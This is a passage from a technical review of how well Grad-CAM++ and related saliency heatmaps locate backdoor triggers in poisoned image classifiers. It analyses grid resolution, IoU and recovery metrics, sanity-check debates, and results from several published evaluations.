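where the bars count pixels. Suppose a 20 × 20 trigger lies inside one cell, and the heatmap lights up that whole cell and nothing else. The found region has 1,024 pixels, of which 400 are trigger, so the IoU is 400/1024, or about 0.39. If the trigger instead lies across the point where four cells meet, and all four light up, the IoU is 400/4096, or about 0.10. The heatmap has picked the right cells both times, and the score differs by a factor of four because of where the trigger happened to fall on the grid.

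Finer grids raise the IoU, though less than one might expect. The table gives the IoU for the same trigger when the heatmap highlights exactly the cells the trigger touches.

| Feature map | Cell, in pixels | IoU, best position | IoU, worst position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 32 × 32 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 28 × 28 | 8 × 8 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 56 × 56 | 4 × 4 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

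Interpolation can raise the score above these values. Bilinear interpolation, a common choice, gives each pixel a distance-weighted average of the values at the nearest cell centres. If one cell in the middle of the grid has the value 1 and all others have 0, the enlarged heatmap peaks at the centre of that cell and fades to zero at the centres of its neighbours. About 630 pixels are above 0.5. A 20 × 20 trigger in the middle of the cell gets an IoU of about 0.63, while one in a corner of the cell gets about 0.40. The heatmap is identical in both cases, so the higher score is due only to where the trigger happens to sit in the cell.

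### Receptive fields

A highlighted cell may also be responding to pixels outside its own square. The receptive field of an activation is the set of input pixels that can affect it. With 3 × 3 filters, the field is 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer, 5 × 5 in the second and 7 × 7 in the third, and layers that halve the resolution make it grow faster. In VGG-16, a cell of the last convolutional layer is 16 pixels wide, but its receptive field is 196 pixels wide. In ResNet-50, the field is more than 400 pixels wide, so a cell can in principle respond to a trigger almost anywhere in a 224 × 224 image.

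Pixels near the centre of the receptive field normally influence an activation more because more paths connect them to it. With two 3 × 3 layers, the centre pixel reaches the output by nine paths and a corner pixel by one. This is why heatmaps point roughly to the right place. But the network's response to a trigger doesn't have to appear at the corresponding position in the feature map.

Grad-CAM++ estimates how much the activations in each grid cell contributed to the class score. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image adds the assumption that this contribution came from the pixels under the cell. A small trigger may well activate neighbouring cells along with its own, so the heatmap can correctly highlight a cell that contains no trigger pixels.

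### Taking the heatmap from an earlier layer

Applying the same formulas at an earlier layer can give a finer heatmap, because earlier layers usually have larger feature maps and always have smaller receptive fields. But early feature maps are less closely connected to the class. They respond to simple patterns such as edges and dark spots, which occur all over an image. If the trigger is a dark spot and a feature map responds to dark spots, the map's weight highlights the other dark spots along with the trigger. A single weight per map loses no information at the last convolutional layer of a network with global average pooling, because the gradient there is the same at every position. In earlier layers the gradient varies between positions, and a single weight can't represent that variation.

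In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) took heatmaps from an earlier layer of a backdoored chest X-ray classifier. They trained a DenseNet-121, a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones, on a public collection of 112,120 radiographs from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 diseases. They added a trigger, a black square of between 1 × 1 and 4 × 4 pixels, to 40% of the training images. With a 3 × 3 trigger, the model at its best gave the target disease a probability of at least 0.6 on 99.9% of poisoned images. It performed as well on clean images as a model trained on clean data.

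Nwadike and colleagues then drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, not Grad-CAM++, from the last convolutional layer and from the 207th of the network's 287 layers. The last layer's heatmap centred on the lungs in the clean version of one X-ray, but shifted towards the breastbone, where the trigger was, in the poisoned version. The earlier layer's heatmap pointed to the trigger more narrowly, though less clearly after twelve passes through the training data than after one or four. They suggest that a few black pixels are a low-level feature, which earlier layers detect better.

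They judged this by eye on a single example image, so it is weak evidence that earlier layers work better in general. It is also doubtful that smaller cells caused the improvement. They chose layer 207 because its feature maps had the same dimensions as those of the final layer. If they meant height and width, the cells were the same size, and a smaller receptive field is a likelier cause. No heatmap of this kind could have outlined their trigger, because a 4 × 4 trigger in a 32 × 32 cell can reach an IoU of only 16/1024, or 0.016. Such a heatmap may still be good enough for a radiologist who only needs to know that the model is reacting to something on the breastbone.

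### Multiplying by guided backpropagation

The other way to get finer detail is to go all the way back to the pixels. Ordinary backpropagation can continue past the feature maps and compute a gradient for each pixel of the image, but the result is noisy. Guided backpropagation gives a cleaner picture by changing what happens at each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient back through a ReLU only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also requires the gradient itself to be positive:

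$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l}>0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}>0]\;R^{l+1},$$

where $f^l$ is the activation, $R$ is the signal travelling backwards, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiply this picture, pixel by pixel, by the enlarged Grad-CAM++ heatmap and call the result Guided Grad-CAM++. A pixel stays bright only if it is bright in both. The corresponding version of Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, does outline triggers better: Lin and colleagues found its IoU to be 73% above Grad-CAM's on average.

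The added detail may not come from the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the new heatmaps with the old. They did this in 17 steps for their largest network, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet. In the second, they trained small networks on shuffled labels until the networks fitted more than 95% of the training images, and compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels. If a heatmap hardly changes in either test, it can't depend much on what the network learned.

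Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their pictures still showed the object's outlines after most of the network had been randomized. Grad-CAM's heatmaps also stayed similar by one measure, which slightly weakens its result.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to edge detectors, which highlight sharp transitions in an image without using any model. They explain the resemblance with a network of one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform area all nine are in the same state, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At an edge the pattern of active units changes, so the gradient changes too, even if the filter is random.

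A white square stuck on a traffic sign has sharp edges, so guided backpropagation would probably draw its outline even in a network with no backdoor. A sharp outline is therefore not evidence that the model responds to the square. A defender can check this with little computation by drawing the guided picture for the same image with a clean or random network of the same design. Guided Grad-CAM++ can still be useful because the coarse heatmap locates the region and the guided picture adds the outline, but it helps little with a faint, blended trigger that has no edges.

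### How far to trust the randomisation tests

*What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, a paper from 2019, challenged the verdict on guided backpropagation. It repeated the test and found that the method did depend on the model's parameters. Later critics have mostly criticised the test itself. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared it with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They replaced the 30 regions that each heatmap scored highest with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation did worse than three gradient methods under randomisation but clearly better under occlusion.

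They give two reasons for the disagreement. The first lies in the usual measure of similarity between heatmaps, SSIM, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}.$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero. A method that outputs pure noise therefore gets an almost perfect score, and plain gradients, which are noisy, get some of the same benefit.

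The second reason is that a faithful heatmap should partly survive the randomisation. Layers below the randomised ones still respond to the same parts of the image, and regions with strong activations tend to keep contributing strongly. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for a single neuron with random weights. If one group of inputs is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, their formula gives the weaker group about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution. Skip connections preserve even more because they carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still strongly correlated with the original ones.

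If the lower layers of a backdoored network respond strongly to the trigger, the heatmap may highlight it even after the upper layers have become random. Grad-CAM++ should be more prone to this than Grad-CAM, because it has no negative map weights to cancel an active region.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a heatmap, but cannot rank the methods that pass. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some methods fail because of the testers' choice of task. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) tries to repair the test with two variants. One averages heatmaps over noisy copies of the image. The other replaces the similarity measure with a measure of how much more complex a heatmap becomes once the whole network is random.

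Researchers still use the test, often with more caution. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies it and the shuffled-label test to object detectors. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists it among its measures of fidelity to the model. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls it a complementary diagnostic, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports it with the warning that scores can stay high for the reasons Binder and colleagues gave. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats passing as necessary but not sufficient. The claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model looks too strong, but the narrower worry remains that it draws a sharp-edged patch whether or not the model uses the patch.

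### From a heatmap to a region

Covering a trigger or scoring its localization requires a definite set of pixels. The simplest rule is a threshold, such as keeping every pixel above 0.5 in the rescaled heatmap. Since rescaling sets the hottest pixel to 1 in every image, this rule also selects a region in images without a trigger. Another rule, used by AntidoteRT, keeps the hottest pixels up to a fixed percentage of the image. A 20 × 20 trigger covers only 0.8% of a 224 × 224 image, so the hottest 10% of pixels can't reach an IoU above 0.08.

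Lin and colleagues instead draw a box, the smallest rectangle that contains all the edges in the heatmap. They find the edges with the Canny detector, which smooths the heatmap, finds where its values change most steeply and links those points. One stray hot spot can therefore stretch the box across the image, and two triggers in opposite corners would produce a single box covering most of the image. They acknowledge that the procedure works only for a single trigger.

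### Scoring the region

Besides IoU, Lin and colleagues use two scores that depend on having the clean original $x$. They put its pixels back inside the found region of the poisoned image and call the result $\hat{x}$. The recovering rate is the share of images that the model then assigns to their true class $y$:

$$\text{RR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[F(\hat{x}_i)=y_i],$$

where $F$ is the backdoored model. The recovering difference measures how much of the trigger is left:

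$$\text{RD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert_0}{\lVert x_i\rVert_0}.$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts non-zero values, so the numerator is the number of trigger pixels outside the found region, and the denominator is roughly the size of the image.

For a 20 × 20 trigger in a 224 × 224 image, the three scores can diverge widely:

| Found region | IoU | RD | True class restored? |
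|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 1.00 | 0 | Yes |
| One 32 × 32 cell containing it | 0.39 | 0 | Yes |
| A 50 × 50 box containing it | 0.16 | 0 | Yes |
| The whole image | 0.008 | 0 | Yes |
| An 8 × 8 box inside the trigger | 0.16 | 0.007 | Depends on the model |
| A region elsewhere | 0 | 0.008 | No |

"Yes" assumes that the model classifies the clean image correctly. Neither the recovering rate nor the recovering difference penalises a region for being too large, so a heatmap that highlighted the whole image would score perfectly on both. Grad-CAM's result on ResNet-50, with an IoU of 0.16 and a recovering rate of 100%, is probably similar to the 50 × 50 box, since Lin and colleagues say that its boxes on this network covered the whole trigger.

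The recovering difference also needs care, because a low value can mean that the method missed the trigger completely. A complete miss scores only 0.008 here, and 0.03 and 0.07 for 40 × 40 and 60 × 60 triggers. Lin and colleagues found that the recovering difference rose with trigger size and concluded that heatmaps are worse at finding large triggers. Some of that rise comes from how the metric is calculated, because a method that missed the same fraction of every trigger would still have a higher recovering difference for larger ones. Dividing by the size of the trigger instead of the image would remove this problem.

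A high IoU doesn't guarantee recovery either. In one AlexNet example, a heatmap from plain backpropagation located a small trigger almost perfectly, but the model still output the wrong class after that region was restored, because the few trigger pixels outside it were enough to set off the backdoor.

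## How well heatmaps of single images find known triggers

Researchers have repeatedly tested whether heatmaps find known triggers since 2020. In five of these tests, they used Grad-CAM or Guided Grad-CAM but not Grad-CAM++, so any conclusion about Grad-CAM++ is an inference from results for similar methods.

### Grad-CAM on squares of different sizes

The oldest of the five tests gives the most detailed figures for Grad-CAM. In 2020, Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 ImageNet classifiers built on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Half of the models had one target class, and the trigger was a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, always in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes each, and the colour, texture or shape of the trigger determined which one the model output. For the test, they sampled 100 validation photographs and used the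 images stamped with the trigger that the model misclassified.

The table shows Grad-CAM's results for the models with one target class. Each entry gives the mean IoU, followed by the recovering rate, the share of images the model classified correctly once the original pixels were restored inside the box.

| Network | Trigger position | 20 × 20 | 40 × 40 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Corner | 0.26, 63% | 0.17, 13% | 0.22, 24% |
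| VGG-16 | Random | 0.23, 51% | 0.42, 58% | 0.23, 22% |
| ResNet-50 | Corner | 0.16, 100% | 0.59, 100% | 0.74, 92% |
| ResNet-50 | Random | 0.17, 97% | 0.63, 91% | 0.40, 47% |
| AlexNet | Corner | 0.35, 49% | 0.40, 63% | 0.18, 57% |
| AlexNet | Random | 0.02, 44% | 0.26, 61% | 0.15, 40% |

The network mattered more than the trigger's size or position. The recovering rate averaged 88% on ResNet-50, 52% on AlexNet and 39% on VGG-16. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the boxes, which covered the whole trigger on ResNet-50 but only a small region inside it on the other two. The result for the 40 × 40 corner trigger on VGG-16 fits this explanation. A 16 × 16 box inside it would have an IoU of 0.16, close to the measured 0.17, and one cell of VGG-16's last feature maps covers 16 × 16 pixels. Restoring so small an area left most of the trigger in place, and the model returned to the true class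 on only 13% of the images.

On ResNet-50, the coarse grid alone could produce the low IoU for the 20 × 20 corner trigger. If only the corner cell is active, interpolation spreads the heat 48 pixels in from both edges at that corner. A box around everything above zero then contains the whole trigger but has an IoU of only 0.17, about as low as the real heatmaps scored.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the apparent improvement with larger corner triggers. A fixed box of 51 × 51 pixels in the corner would have an IoU of 0.15, 0.62 and 0.72 with the three triggers, and the measured values were 0.16, 0.59 and 0.74. The heatmaps may have hardly changed while the trigger grew closer to the size of the box. This doesn't explain the results for the 60 × 60 trigger at random positions, where both scores fell sharply and the heatmaps evidently missed much of the trigger.

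Heatmaps with a higher IoU can be less useful to a defender. With eight target classes and corner triggers that differed in texture, Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.15 on ResNet-50 and 0.45 on AlexNet. Restoring the pixels in the box brought back the true class on 96% of the images with ResNet-50, but on only 18% with AlexNet.

### Grad-CAM against other methods

Lin and colleagues tested six other methods on the same models. Three of them need only gradients: plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The other three change the image and watch the output. Occlusion slides a blank window across the image, feature ablation blanks fixed groups of pixels, and LIME blanks random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the results. Averaging their figures over the 18 models with one target class gives:

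| Method | Mean IoU | Mean recovering rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 74% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 73% |
| Plain gradients | 0.46 | 74% |
| LIME | 0.43 | 82% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 71% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 58% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 60% |

Grad-CAM had the lowest IoU and nearly the lowest recovering rate. LIME was best at restoring the true class, and on the models with eight target classes it had the highest recovering rate in 14 of 18 cases. But the methods that change the image are slow. Feature ablation took more than 75 seconds to produce one heatmap for a VGG-16, while the gradient methods need only one backward pass.

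These scores depend on the box, which one stray hot spot can stretch. In 2024, Yang and colleagues avoided the box by ranking the pixels. They take the hottest $k$ per cent of the heatmap as the found region $F_k$, put the clean image's pixels back there, and record how often the model still outputs the target class. They also measure trigger recall, the share of the trigger $T$ that lies in the found region:

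$$\text{TR} = \frac{|F_k\cap T|}{|T|}.$$

If $k$ is set so that the found region is as large as the trigger, a recall of $r$ corresponds to an IoU of $r/(2-r)$. Finding half of the trigger therefore gives an IoU of one third.

They compared nine methods on ResNets for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using a half-transparent trigger that succeeded on at least 99.8% of poisoned images. Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and FullGrad, enlarge coarse grids. Three use gradients at the pixels, and four sum these gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. Grad-CAM and FullGrad generally did worst. Grad-CAM's results also varied more than most between ResNets of different depths, consistent with the differences between networks in the older test. Guided Grad-CAM was much better than Grad-CAM on all three datasets. The best methods for finding trigger pixels were SmoothGrad, which averages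 gradients over noisy copies of the image, and AGI, which follows gradients from adversarial versions of it.

Yang and colleagues computed Grad-CAM from the softmax probability because they found that the coarse methods did better that way. This goes against the advice to use the class score, which Cai's axolotl example supports. But the probability may work better on a poisoned image. In Cai's formula, a heatmap from the probability subtracts the heatmaps of competing classes, and the main competitor is usually the true class. Subtracting its heatmap would remove heat from the object and leave the trigger. The difference between using the probability and using the score shrank as the number of classes grew, so the choice may matter little for an ImageNet model.

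Both tests compare heatmap methods only with each other. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) added a baseline that ignores the model, an edge detector, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted several 64 × 64 patches in a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, including a smiley face that made the model output "bullfrog". Each patch appeared at random positions, with varied colours, added noise and blurred borders, so that the network couldn't just learn to respond to a sharp outline. On the ResNet-50, the patches produced the intended output on 92% to 98% of images.

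They then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 poisoned images and computed the correlation between each heatmap $h$ and the mask $m$, which is 1 inside the trigger and 0 elsewhere:

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(h,m)}{\sigma_h\,\sigma_m}.$$

Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, but Guided Grad-CAM, the only member of the Grad-CAM family tested, did not.

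The triggers' borders may explain this poor result for the method with the highest mean IoU in the 2020 test. The grey squares had sharp outlines, which guided backpropagation tends to draw whether or not the model uses them, while the patches used by Casper and colleagues had none. Their measure also gives a low score to a heatmap that mixes large positive and negative values inside the trigger, because these cancel out in the correlation. Yang and colleagues found that gradient methods consistently did better with the signs removed, so some of the 16 methods may have found the trigger and still scored badly.

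The results for occlusion are harder to explain. It was the best method in this test, but in the 2020 test its IoU was only 0.10 to 0.23 on 60 × 60 triggers at random positions. The triggers in the two tests are nearly the same size, so the difference must come from the window settings, the scoring or the models.

### When the heatmap highlights the object

Grad-CAM did worst of all in a test with a less conspicuous attack. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, planted backdoors without showing the trigger or a wrong label in the training data. To make a model classify mountain bikes as iPods, for example, the attacker starts from an iPod photograph $t$ and searches for an image $z$ that looks almost the same, but whose internal features $f(z)$ resemble those of a mountain bike carrying the trigger, $\tilde{s}$:

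$$\min_z \lVert f(z)-f(\tilde{s})\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z-t\rVert_\infty<\epsilon.$$

The image still looks like an iPod and is labeled "iPod". Subramanya and colleagues added 600 such images to ImageNet's training set for each of ten pairs of classes, then trained only the last layer of each network. At test time, they stamped a 30 × 30 trigger on images of the first class, drew a heatmap for the predicted class, and covered the hottest point with a black block the size of the trigger.

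| Network | Heatmap method | Attack success | Success after blocking | IoU of block and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 55.0% | 49.0% | 0.19 |
| ResNet-18 | Grad-CAM | 41.8% | 42.6% | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 34.8% | 37.2% | 0.04 |
| ViT-Base | GradRollout | 61.4% | 16.4% | 0.47 |
| PatchConv | GradRollout | 38.4% | 14.4% | 0.27 |
| CaiT | GradRollout | 83.9% | 31.0% | 0.66 |

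On the first three networks, which are convolutional, the block usually missed the trigger. On the ResNets, the attack even succeeded slightly more often afterwards. GradRollout, which multiplies a transformer's attention weights by gradients, was much better at finding the trigger on the other three networks. FullGrad and Score-CAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, did no better than Grad-CAM on ResNet-18. Subramanya and colleagues conclude that the failures are due to convolutional networks, not the heatmap method.

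That conclusion goes too far, because convolution alone can't explain the result. The two groups also differ in heatmap method, and PatchConv, which was counted as a transformer, is a convolutional network with an attention layer in place of the final averaging. In the 2020 test, Grad-CAM found triggers on ResNet-50, often well enough to undo the attack on nearly every image.

Some of the variation in IoU probably comes from failed attacks. When an attack failed, the network did not predict the target class, so there was no reason to expect the predicted class's heatmap to highlight the trigger. If the averages include those images, dividing the IoU by the attack's success rate roughly corrects for them, giving 0.70 to 0.79 for the second group of networks and 0.11 to 0.35 for the first. This accounts for most of the spread within the second group, but a large gap between the groups remains.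 The coarse grid doesn't explain the gap either. On a ResNet, a 30 × 30 block at the centre of the right cell would have an average IoU of about 0.4 with a randomly placed trigger, which is above the first group's corrected range.

More likely, these backdoors rely partly on the object. The last layer learned to assign "iPod" to the combined features of a mountain bike and the trigger, so the bike's features probably also raise the score for "iPod". The earlier layers never learned to respond to the trigger in particular. In a ResNet, the hottest cell of a Grad-CAM heatmap is the position that contributes most to the class score, so the heatmap may have been correct to highlight the bike, even though the trigger changed the prediction. In one ResNet-50 example, the heatmap extended over the trigger, but its peak was on the object. Blocking the peak also cut the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean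 images from 73.9% to 63.5%, which suggests that the block often covered parts of the object that the model needed.

### Triggers with no clear outline

A square patch is easy for a heatmap to locate because it has a definite place. Yang and colleagues also tested ISSBA, an attack in which a neural network adds a different, nearly invisible pattern to each image. Grad-CAM and FullGrad can't mark individual pixels, yet on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB they came close to the finer methods. This result reflects how easily the pattern is disrupted more than how well the heatmaps locate it. On larger images, restoring pixels chosen at random was enough to undo the attack, so the researchers left ImageNet out of this part of the test.

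Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, tested three unusual triggers on medical images. In brain scans, one trigger raised every black background pixel from 0 to 1, and another shifted pixels according to a smooth random pattern called Perlin noise. In photographs of skin lesions, the third trigger was pen marks that doctors had drawn on the skin. Nikulins et al. poisoned 10% of the training images and trained a ResNet-50 for each trigger. The background trigger succeeded on all poisoned test images, and the other two on 96%.

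Heatmaps from Guided Grad-CAM, plain gradients and a method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value all highlighted the pen marks. Only plain gradients highlighted the background trigger, while the other two methods highlighted other parts of the scan. The multiplication method probably failed because the altered background is still almost black, so any gradient there is multiplied by a value close to zero. Guided Grad-CAM may have failed because a uniform background has no edges for guided backpropagation to highlight.

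Nikulins and colleagues show these heatmaps for single examples and don't report an IoU. As further evidence, they give deletion and insertion curves for 25 images per trigger. For a deletion curve, they replace the highest-ranked pixels, 250 at a time, and record the model's confidence after each step. An insertion curve does the reverse, starting from a blank image. With the Perlin noise trigger, the curves were too noisy to show much about which regions mattered. It is doubtful that the deletion curves for the pen marks prove, as they claim, that all three methods located the marks. The replacement pixels were white, and the model classified an entirely white image as malignant, the target class, with 100% confidence. Replacing a pen mark with white could therefore push the prediction towards the same class as the mark does.

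### What carries over to Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM++ combines the same feature maps as Grad-CAM and enlarges the result in the same way, so the grid limits both methods. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ would also get a low IoU for a 20 × 20 trigger. Neither method can find a trigger that leaves no trace in the last feature maps.

Where Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ differ, Grad-CAM++ could well be worse at distinguishing a trigger from the rest of the image. An invented example with two positions in a ResNet's grid, one on the object and one on the trigger, shows why. Suppose feature maps with positive weights for the target class contribute 5 on the object and 8 on the trigger, while those with negative weights contribute −6 and −1. Grad-CAM adds these up to −1 and 7, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so only the trigger is highlighted. Grad-CAM+ drops the negative weights, which leaves 5 and 8, and a threshold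 at half the maximum would include both positions. The position weights in Grad-CAM++ would make little difference if they are close to 1/2, and they would reduce the trigger's lead further if a few strong feature maps respond to the trigger.

Grad-CAM++ could do better than Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and AlexNet. Grad-CAM's boxes were too small to remove the trigger on these networks, and a heatmap that covers more of the trigger would raise the recovering rate. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also found the largest advantage for Grad-CAM++ on these two networks when they tested ordinary photographs. But Grad-CAM++ would probably not have made the blocking defence of Subramanya and colleagues work, because removing the negative weights can only add heat to the object.

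Results for Guided Grad-CAM apply more directly to Guided Grad-CAM++. In the 2020 test, guided backpropagation alone had a mean IoU of 0.49, and multiplying it by the Grad-CAM heatmap raised this only to 0.51. Most of the outline thus came from guided backpropagation, which Guided Grad-CAM++ uses unchanged. Guided Grad-CAM++ should therefore do well on sharp-edged squares and have the same trouble as Guided Grad-CAM with blurred patches and uniform backgrounds. The work by Yang and colleagues is less certain evidence here, since they describe their version as using plain gradients for the fine detail.

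### Does the model use the whole trigger?

Any score that compares a heatmap with the trigger's outline is valid only if the model relies on everything inside the outline. The tester knows which pixels the attacker changed, but not which of them the model learned to use. Suppose the model responds only to the left half of a square trigger, and the heatmap marks exactly that half. The heatmap is correct, but its IoU is only 0.5. Its correlation with the trigger mask is higher, at 0.69 for a 64 × 64 trigger in a 224 × 224 image, but still well below the 1.0 that a correct heatmap should get.

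The recovering rate avoids part of this problem because it measures the model's response. If the backdoor depends on the left half of the trigger, restoring that half brings back the true class, and the heatmap gets full credit. But if either half can set off the backdoor, restoring one leaves the other active, and the heatmap gets no credit for highlighting a region the model may have used.

Some triggers are redundant in this way. In Lin and colleagues' AlexNet example, a few leftover pixels were enough to keep the wrong class. When Nikulins and colleagues progressively removed the most important parts of the background trigger, the model's confidence did not fall right away, and they suggest that the remaining background was still sufficient. The low recovering rates on VGG-16 could therefore mean that Grad-CAM missed most of what the model used, or that it marked one of several sufficient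 parts.

The way Yang and colleagues train their models is good evidence that nothing outside the trigger causes the change in prediction, but it doesn't show that the model uses every part of the trigger. They also measure how much of the trigger's effect on the target class score $S^t$ remains after restoring the found region:

$$\frac{S^t(\hat{x})-S^t(x)}{S^t(x')-S^t(x)},$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ the poisoned one and $\hat{x}$ the partly restored one. The value is 1 if the full effect remains and 0 if none does. A heatmap that finds half of the trigger's effect gets partial credit, even if the predicted class doesn't change. They apply the same idea to the true class, and found that restoring the marked pixels lowered the target class's score more successfully than it raised that of the true class.

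Yang and colleagues found that making the trigger more visible didn't improve trigger recall. They suggest that a clear trigger is easy to learn and requires little adjustment of the model's weights. A model may also be able to recognise a clear trigger from a small part, but need to combine evidence from the whole area when the trigger is faint. Recall would then be lower for the clear trigger even if the heatmaps were equally accurate in both cases.

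The other two groups have partial answers. Casper and colleagues blurred the borders of their patches and varied the colours. This rules out some shortcuts, but the model could still recognise the smiley face by its eyes. They describe their test as one source of evidence about a method's usefulness, not a sufficient measure of it. Subramanya and colleagues argue that the trigger must be the sole reason for the misclassification, since nothing else in the image changed. That shows that the trigger changed the prediction, but not which part of the trigger was responsible.

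A tester could check the assumption by stamping only parts of the trigger. A square trigger cut into quarters has 15 combinations of one or more quarters, so the check takes 15 runs of the model per image. If the top left quarter sets off the backdoor on its own and the other three together don't, that quarter is a better standard for judging the heatmap than the whole square.

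## Why one image's heatmap may not describe the model

A heatmap can mark exactly the pixels that set off the backdoor in one image and still be a poor guide to the next. Usman and colleagues argue that a heatmap computed from a single input may be "over fitted to the specific input", and imprecise if the image is noisy. They conclude that it is no use for finding the vulnerable part of unseen images, so they combine heatmaps from many images.

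Overfitting normally means that training has adjusted a model to accidents of its training data. Grad-CAM++ computes a heatmap without adjusting anything, using one forward pass, one backward pass and some arithmetic while the network's weights stay fixed. The term would better suit some related methods, such as Opti-CAM, which Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) describe in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. Opti-CAM searches for the map weights that give the highest class score when the network receives only the highlighted parts of the image, and that search could well end with weights that suit only that image.

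For Grad-CAM++, the claim can mean three things:

- **Specificity:** the heatmap correctly describes how the model scored this image, but the score depends on the rest of the scene as well as the trigger.
- **Noise:** small, harmless changes to the image alter the gradients, and the heatmap changes with them.
- **Unfaithfulness:** the heatmap misstates what the model used, even on this image.

Usman and colleagues seem to mean specificity and noise. Unfaithfulness is arguably the most serious of the three problems, because an unfaithful heatmap is wrong even about the one image it covers.

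### Scene content and trigger in one map

Suppose the traffic-sign classifier receives two signs with the white-square trigger, and consider the heat for class 28 before rescaling. On a triangular warning sign, the red border gets a heat of 4 and the square gets 8 (both numbers are invented). A round blue sign has no red border, so only the square gets heat. Both heatmaps could be perfectly accurate. But a defender who saw only the first would count the border among the suspicious pixels, because that heatmap doesn't show which of the two regions will matter on other signs.

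The map weights can also change from image to image. In a network with global average pooling and a linear output, the gradient of the class score at the last feature maps is the same for every image. It can differ between images if dense layers with ReLUs follow the feature maps. In a dense layer, every unit receives every output of the previous layer. For a network of this kind, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that Grad-CAM's weight for a feature map is proportional to a sum over all paths from that map to the class score that pass only through active hidden units. Each path contributes the product of the connection weights along it. Different images can activate different hidden units, which changes the paths included in the sum and so can change the map's weight.

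A trigger can change the heat on the sign's border without changing the border's activations. If the trigger activates a hidden unit that also receives input from the border, the border can then affect the score through that unit. The classifiers of Usman and colleagues have two dense layers after the convolutional ones, so their heatmaps could also vary in this way.

### Gradients that change with invisible noise

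Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that gradients look noisy because the slope of the class score fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. They tracked the gradient at one pixel while gradually blending an image into a slightly noisy copy. A person could not tell the two images apart, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. The gradient at that pixel still changed a great deal, even relative to the largest gradient in the image.

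A function of one variable shows how this can happen:

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x).$$

The function $x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.1, so for most purposes it rises steadily. But its slope is $1 + 10\cos(100x)$, which swings between −9 and 11, so the slope at a single point is nearly useless as a description of the function. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise in $x$ with a standard deviation of 0.03 gives a value between about 0.89 and 1.11.

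SmoothGrad does the same for an image:

1. Choose a noise level. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking heatmaps with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values.
2. Make $n$ copies of the image, and add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of each copy.
3. Compute the pixel gradients of the same class score for each copy.
4. Average them position by position.

In symbols, if $M_c(x)$ is the gradient heatmap for class $c$, the smoothed heatmap is

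$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} M_c(x+\epsilon_r), \qquad \epsilon_r\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. That is consistent with averaging, which reduces independent noise in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Fifty copies reduce the noise to about 14% of its original size, and 100 copies only reduce it to 10%.

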